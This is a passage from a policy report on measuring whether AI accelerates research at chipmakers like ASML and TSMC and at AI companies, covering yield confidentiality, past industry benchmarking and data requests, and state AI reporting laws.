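| The same | 25% a year | Down 29% | Nothing |
| The same | 35% a year | The same | The decline has stopped |
| The same | 50% a year | Up 43% | The decline has reversed |

The result in the third row is the one to watch for, since it could appear years before the one in the fourth. But it depends on how one counts AI as part of research effort. If effort means the number of human researchers, all the work AI does will raise measured research productivity. If effort means spending, and companies spend as much on AI as they save on salaries, measured productivity may not rise. It would be best to report both measures.

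Companies developed EUV for decades before it helped them make denser chips, so research productivity may jump when an old project succeeds. The ratio should therefore cover about ten years, which makes it a late indicator. Transistor density has also become a less complete measure of progress, because chipmakers now improve performance by stacking chips and joining them in new ways.

ASML's own figures allow a rough version of the same calculation. It spent an average of €3.5 billion a year on research from 2021 to 2024, while wafers per hour grew by 8% a year. If it spends at least €4.7 billion a year to achieve the same growth until 2030, its research productivity will have fallen by at least a quarter. Rising wages account for some of the increase in spending, and the research budget also covers High-NA, older types of machine and inspection equipment.

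ASML expected research costs of about €1.2 billion in both the first and third quarters of 2026, a yearly rate of €4.8 billion. That is about 2% more than in 2025. Spending had grown by an average of 15% a year since 2019. If spending stays flat and ASML still keeps to its schedule, the fall in research productivity will have slowed or stopped.

ASML could get more research out of each euro by removing a layer of managers, not only by using AI. In January 2026, it announced a reorganisation that could cut 1,700 jobs, mostly in leadership, after engineers complained that slow internal processes kept them from engineering.

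### What AI does at ASML

ASML already uses AI in its products and in its own work. Its software for correcting mask patterns is faster and more accurate because of machine learning. In 2025, the company invested €1.3 billion in the French AI developer Mistral AI for a stake of about 11%. Mistral AI's *ASML and Mistral* (2026) lists the first joint projects: agents that look for software faults early, analysis of machine logs to find the causes of problems, and automatic writing of technical documents.

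These are plausible ways to save engineers' time. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, writes that the company uses AI in research to bring products to market sooner, but neither he nor Mistral AI gives a measured reduction in time. Mistral sells the AI and ASML owns part of Mistral, so both would benefit from a good result. Even a published figure would therefore need a comparison with similar projects that did not use the AI.

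Dassen also writes that his finance team tracks AI projects by output per person. That measure suits repeated work such as answering support requests, but a new EUV machine appears only every few years, and until then the engineers' output is mostly unfinished. Measuring repeated tasks within a project would give earlier results. ASML could randomly assign some software faults to engineers with the new agents and others to engineers with its existing tools, then record how long each repair takes and whether the fault comes back. Faster repairs would show uplift, but they would bring the next machine forward only if software were delaying it.

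The clearest time saving in ASML's annual report comes from new hardware. Its latest inspection machine scans wafers with 25 electron beams instead of one and can reveal defects up to a month and a half earlier than electrical tests at the end of production. For a wafer that spends 104 days in the factory, this could let a chipmaker learn from defects considerably sooner. A chipmaker that introduced this machine and an AI system in the same year could easily credit the AI with a faster production ramp-up that came mostly from the extra beams.

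## Getting confidential data from chipmakers and AI companies

TSMC could probably work out from its own records whether AI has shortened a production ramp. Anthropic has already let METR search its records to answer a similar question, but Anthropic then removed most of the best evidence from the published version. Anyone who wants more such data first has to understand what the companies are protecting.

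### What a yield figure gives away

Suppose a factory spends $20,000 to make a wafer that holds 65 large AI chips. Each working chip costs about $680 at a yield of 45% and about $460 at 67%. A customer who learned that yield had risen that much could demand most of the $220 saving as a discount, and a competitor would know how far it could cut its own prices before the factory stopped matching them. Both would also learn how far along the factory was with its newest process.

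Contracts are another obstacle, because chipmakers and their clients commonly sign agreements to keep order details secret (Park, *Chipmakers balk at U.S. survey arguing information is secret*). Anyone who knows a chip's yield can infer a lot about what the customer pays for it, so a chipmaker may need the customer's permission to share yield data.

Statistical agencies usually protect companies by publishing averages. This works badly for the 2-nanometre class, where the main producers are TSMC, Intel and Samsung. Suppose firm A has a yield of 80% and a survey reports that A and B average 65%. A can calculate B's yield at once:

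2 × 65 − 80 = 50%.

Adding a third firm to the average gives each firm's figure only limited protection. If the average is 60% and A's own figure is 80%, A knows that B's and C's figures add up to 100%, but not what each one is. If a leak then shows that C is between 35% and 45%, A can work out that B is between 55% and 65%. A median would be worse than an average, because the median of three firms is one firm's exact figure.

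Outsiders can do the same when a firm joins the survey. If A and B had an average yield of 65% in spring, and A, B and C averaged 60% in summer, then C's yield is about 50% (3 × 60 − 2 × 65), provided A's and B's yields haven't changed much.

Publishing changes would be safer. Each firm could divide the length of its latest ramp by the length of its previous one. If firm A's ratio is 0.9 and the average for firms A and B is 0.8, A can work out that B's ratio is 0.7. But A learns only that B has got faster, not what B's chips cost. The change is also more useful than the underlying figure to someone looking for acceleration.

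### The Berkeley programme

Chipmakers have let outsiders compare their factories before. In April 1991, the University of California, Berkeley, started the Competitive Semiconductor Manufacturing programme, which compared yield, cycle time (how long a wafer takes to get through the factory) and equipment productivity. *Benchmarking foreign electronics technologies*, a report based largely on the programme's data, describes how it worked. Two professors, David Hodges and Robert Leachman, directed a team of engineers, economists and business researchers, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded the programme. The team tested its questionnaires at three plants in 1991, revised them, and began the main study in mid-1992 with producers from Asia, Europe and the United States.

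The researchers sent out forms, signed nondisclosure agreements, visited the factories and obtained detailed data on "all critical aspects of their manufacturing experience", according to Berglund (1999), *Particle control or process control?*. To keep the comparisons fair, they grouped factories by technology generation and by whether they made memory or logic chips.

Neil Berglund, an engineer who took part, noticed that some factories tried to raise yield mainly by removing dust and other particles, while others concentrated on process control, which means keeping every step as close as possible to its intended settings. The factories with the strictest process control tended to have higher yields, for both memory and logic chips and in every generation.

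Berglund offers two explanations. Engineers may blame particles for failures caused by drifting settings, and so spend time on the wrong problem. Alternatively, a well-controlled process may make new faults easier to spot, so engineers learn faster. The second explanation would matter for AI because fault-finding software should also work better in a factory with less background variation. But this is a correlation that one participant observed, and factories with strict process control may just have had better managers.

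Berglund's article names no company, and it didn't need to. Researchers can publish what distinguishes good factories from bad ones without publishing anybody's yield.

Companies took part partly because many had seats on the programme's advisory board, which helped choose the research questions, and because nondisclosure agreements limited the risk of sharing data. American firms also had a pressing reason to want comparisons, since they were behind Japanese companies. The National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003) reports that US factories had been getting 80% to 90% of their wafers to the end of the production line, while Japanese companies managed 98% and produced roughly twice as much per production worker.

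### Could it work at the leading edge?

Ordinary chipmakers still compare factories this way through FabMAX, a yearly benchmark run by the industry association SEMI. It has more than 200 measures, including cycle time and the number of engineers. According to SEMI's *FOA Surveys & Benchmarks*, each factory's staff know only their own factory's code, such as "fab07", and only factories that contribute data receive the results.

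However, FabMAX data would not be enough to answer the question about AI. SEMI lists the survey's regions as the Americas, Japan and Europe, which leaves out the factories in Taiwan and South Korea where TSMC and Samsung do most of their advanced work. The yield measures SEMI lists include line yield, the share of wafers that reach the end of the line, but not defect density. A code would also not hide the identity of a factory that reports its technology and number of metal layers if it is the only one in the survey making 2-nanometre chips.

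Chipmakers have recently tried closer sharing at least once. At a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, several chip manufacturers merged their data to look for improvements, which the workshop's report calls an "unprecedented industry demonstration", according to Semiconductor Engineering's *AI With Open And Scaled Data Sharing in IC Manufacturing (NIST)*. The workshop brought together 32 factory engineers and data scientists, according to the Manufacturing Leadership Council. Chipmakers can still share data, then, but the word "unprecedented" suggests they rarely do.

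Repeating the full Berkeley programme at the leading edge probably isn't worth the effort of persuading every company to take part. TSMC is ahead, so it would learn little from a comparison with Intel and Samsung, while they would learn a lot. A study within one company avoids this problem. For example, researchers could compare TSMC's N2 factories with one another and with its N3 factories without showing rivals any data.

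### What chipmakers gave Washington in 2021

A government can press companies for data harder than a university can. During the 2021 chip shortage, the US Department of Commerce sent the industry 26 questions, 13 for producers and 13 for users. In its *Notice of Request for Public Comments* (2021), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security asked producers for their order backlogs, inventories, spare capacity and top three customers for each product. It also asked how many days each phase of production took in 2019 and 2021, a measure close to cycle time, but it did not ask about yield.

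Answers were voluntary, and companies could mark parts of them confidential. But Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, if they didn't cooperate, and repeated the threat on the day of the deadline, according to Bloomberg's *All Major Chipmakers Pledge to Give U.S. Requested Data*.

Chipmakers objected mainly to the questions about customers. TSMC's general counsel said the company "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data", as quoted in SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). eeNews Analog reported that a Korean official feared a leak would make it easy for clients to play chipmakers off against each other.

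| Company | What it did |
| --- | --- |
| TSMC | Filed three documents without customer-specific information |
| Samsung | Grouped sales by use, such as cars or phones, and asked for full confidentiality |
| SK Hynix | Also grouped sales by use, and made part of its answer public |

The first row comes from Caixin Global's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021), and the other two come from Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021). The Hankyoreh article also reports that the US government had agreed to the grouping as a compromise.

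The U.S. Department of Commerce received more than 150 responses to its request for information, including from nearly every major producer. *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) gives medians and general findings instead of company figures. These still showed that buyers' median stock of the scarcest chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five, and that the main bottleneck was a lack of wafer production capacity.

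Confidentiality and a legal threat were therefore enough to get industry-wide data, but not the names of customers. Someone asking about AI should avoid requesting data that belongs to a customer. A chipmaker can more easily share the defect density on its own test design than the yield of an Nvidia chip, and defect density is also the better measure of progress.

Compelling companies to report data also has limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023), conducted under the Defense Production Act, covers companies that design, make or distribute chips in the United States, and estimates that only 12% of the world's wafer fabrication happens there. Financial incentives may work better. The surveyed companies planned more than $200 billion of US projects by 2032 and expected governments to pay for 19% on average. A government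 could require a small amount of confidential reporting in return for such support.

### What AI companies could report

AI companies usually publish benchmark scores only when they release a model. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra proposed that they instead report their highest internal score every three months. People outside a company would then find out about a much stronger model within three months, even if the company used it in its own research for half a year before releasing it.

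Cotra also wants to know what share of code changes AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. This measure is much stricter than the usual figure for AI-written code. A company whose AI writes 90% of the code while people review all of it would score zero. A rising share would show that the company trusts AI to check AI, and that human review is delaying less of the work. The share could also rise because the company had become careless, or because AI was splitting its work into many trivial changes. The company should therefore also report defects and the size of the changes.

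Companies have little objection to publishing benchmark scores, but they are more protective of how fast they make research discoveries. Cotra pointed out that revealing a fast pace can attract imitators and revealing a slow one can worry investors.

Chan and colleagues rate how sensitive each of their metrics is. They give benchmark results and staff surveys a low rating, and AI's role in major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, a high one. Benchmark results and staff surveys are easy to obtain, but a sceptic is most likely to dismiss them. For some of the metrics that are harder to obtain, including how a company divides its compute, they suggest that governments collect the data confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

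Cotra considered a similar arrangement, in which companies would send their figures to a third party that published only an anonymous total. She doubted this would solve the problem, because there are so few companies that people could guess which was which. The same difficulty applies to chip yields. Totals would be safer for quantities that change slowly and that several companies report. They would be least safe when one company pulls ahead, which is when people would most want the information.

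Outside assessors can get around this by looking at one company at a time. They can also ask what a number means, which isn't possible with a form. METR's view of bottlenecks at Anthropic changed several times as it saw more. But the company chooses whether to invite assessors back, which gives those who depend on the invitation some reason to soften their criticism.

### What the law requires about internal use

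Three US states have passed laws that apply to the largest AI developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Law | What developers must provide | Who sees it | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
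| New York, RAISE Act | A similar summary every three months | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may share it with other agencies | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A yearly independent audit of whether the company follows its safety framework | State authorities get the full report, the public a redacted summary | January 2028 |

None of these laws, as the sources describe them, requires companies to report how much AI speeds up research. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A company that doubled the pace of its research could judge that this created no such risk and leave it out of the summary it sends California.

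California also keeps the summaries secret, exempting them from public records requests and limiting access to officials who need to know. The redaction rule for published documents helps outsiders more. A company that redacts a document must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

New York may be able to go further without a new law. Its office can make rules that add reporting or publication requirements, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and could perhaps use this power to ask companies what share of their research AI does. From 2028, the office must also send the governor and other authorities a yearly report with anonymous totals of safety incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Because the law covers only a handful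 of companies, readers may be able to work out which ones had the incidents.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of AI companies, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. But the auditors will check whether a company follows its safety framework, and compliance doesn't show how fast the company is developing AI.

There is no federal equivalent. In July 2026, members of Congress introduced the bipartisan Frontier Act, which would require independent evaluation and incident reports (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). In late November, such proposals had still not become law (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). A framework from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation comes closest to what someone tracking AI's effect on its own development would want, because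 it would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

### Publish the data or show it to a few people?

Wiblin suggested to Cotra that companies might share more with a government body that could keep secrets. He had worked at Australia's Productivity Commission, which had the power to demand almost any document from any company, though he never saw it do so.

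Cotra thought this was better than nothing but preferred publication. Nobody yet knows which indicators matter most, so she wants many researchers to analyse the data and argue about it. An agency with ten or even 50 people might not understand the evidence quickly enough, or feel confident enough to raise an alarm. If it did raise one, other people would still have to believe it. She compared this to the early debate about COVID, where a warning had to reach the whole of society. She said it would help a lot if a known sceptic such as Narayanan looked at the data and announced that he had changed his mind.

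Leaks are no substitute for confidential data from the companies. Cotra expects that news of a rapid acceleration might well get out through employees, but a rumour at a San Francisco party gives a government very little to act on.

The argument for confidentiality is that companies will share more. No company would publish the roughly 100 pages that METR wrote about Anthropic, and a detailed description of how AI speeds up research could help every competitor speed up its own. Publication could then cause some of the acceleration it was meant to warn about. This argument is stronger for methods than for results, because a rival learns little it can copy from a statement that AI now reviews 30% of a company's code changes.

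It therefore makes sense to publish a few simple results on a fixed schedule and give assessors access to the rest. Cotra's aim can be partly achieved even for the results that stay secret. If a company let in two assessors, one who expects fast change and one who doesn't, and both reached the same conclusion, the public would have much better reason to believe it than if either had done the assessment alone.

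Secrets also become less valuable over time. A chipmaker's defect curves from 2018 or 2020 can hardly help a competitor now, but researchers need them to establish how long a normal ramp takes. An AI company's research results may lose value even faster.

### A minimum request to a chipmaker

A request to a chipmaker should be short enough that the company can't reasonably call it a burden. It should include the following for each factory that ramps a new process, and ideally for two or three earlier process generations.

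| Item | How to record it | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defect density | Monthly from the start of the ramp, on a test design that stays the same | Shows how fast the factory learns |
| Wafers finished | Monthly | Separates better learning from more practice |
| Cycle time | Median days from first step to last, monthly | Shows whether each round of learning got shorter |
| Engineering hours | Monthly hours spent finding and fixing defects | Shows whether AI saves or replaces engineers' work |
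| AI adoption | Date, factory and task for each major system or new version | Shows whether improvement followed AI |

For a two-year ramp, the first four items come to 96 numbers per factory. The company would have to define the start of the ramp the same way each time, for example as the month the factory finished its first 1,000 wafers.

Suppose an earlier process took 21 months to get from 0.40 defects per square centimetre to 0.10, using 60,000 wafers and 600,000 engineering hours, and the next process makes the same improvement in 14 months. If it used 120,000 wafers and the same number of hours, extra practice is a good explanation for the speedup. If it used 40,000 wafers and 300,000 hours, the engineers learned more from each wafer with half the work, and either AI helped or the process was easier. The dates when each factory adopted AI help to show which, because an easier process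 should help every factory from the start, whereas an effect of AI should appear first in the factories that adopted it first.

An assessor would need the real figures, under a nondisclosure agreement. For publication, the company could index the first month's defect density to 100 and report everything else relative to the previous generation. This would hide its costs but still show any change in how fast it learns.

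The dates when factories adopt AI tools are the most urgent data to record. Factories already record defects, wafers and cycle times, so a researcher could ask for those in 2030. But by then, few engineers will remember which month an AI tool went from a trial on two machines to daily use across the factory. A chipmaker that doesn't want to share anything yet can still start recording these dates now.
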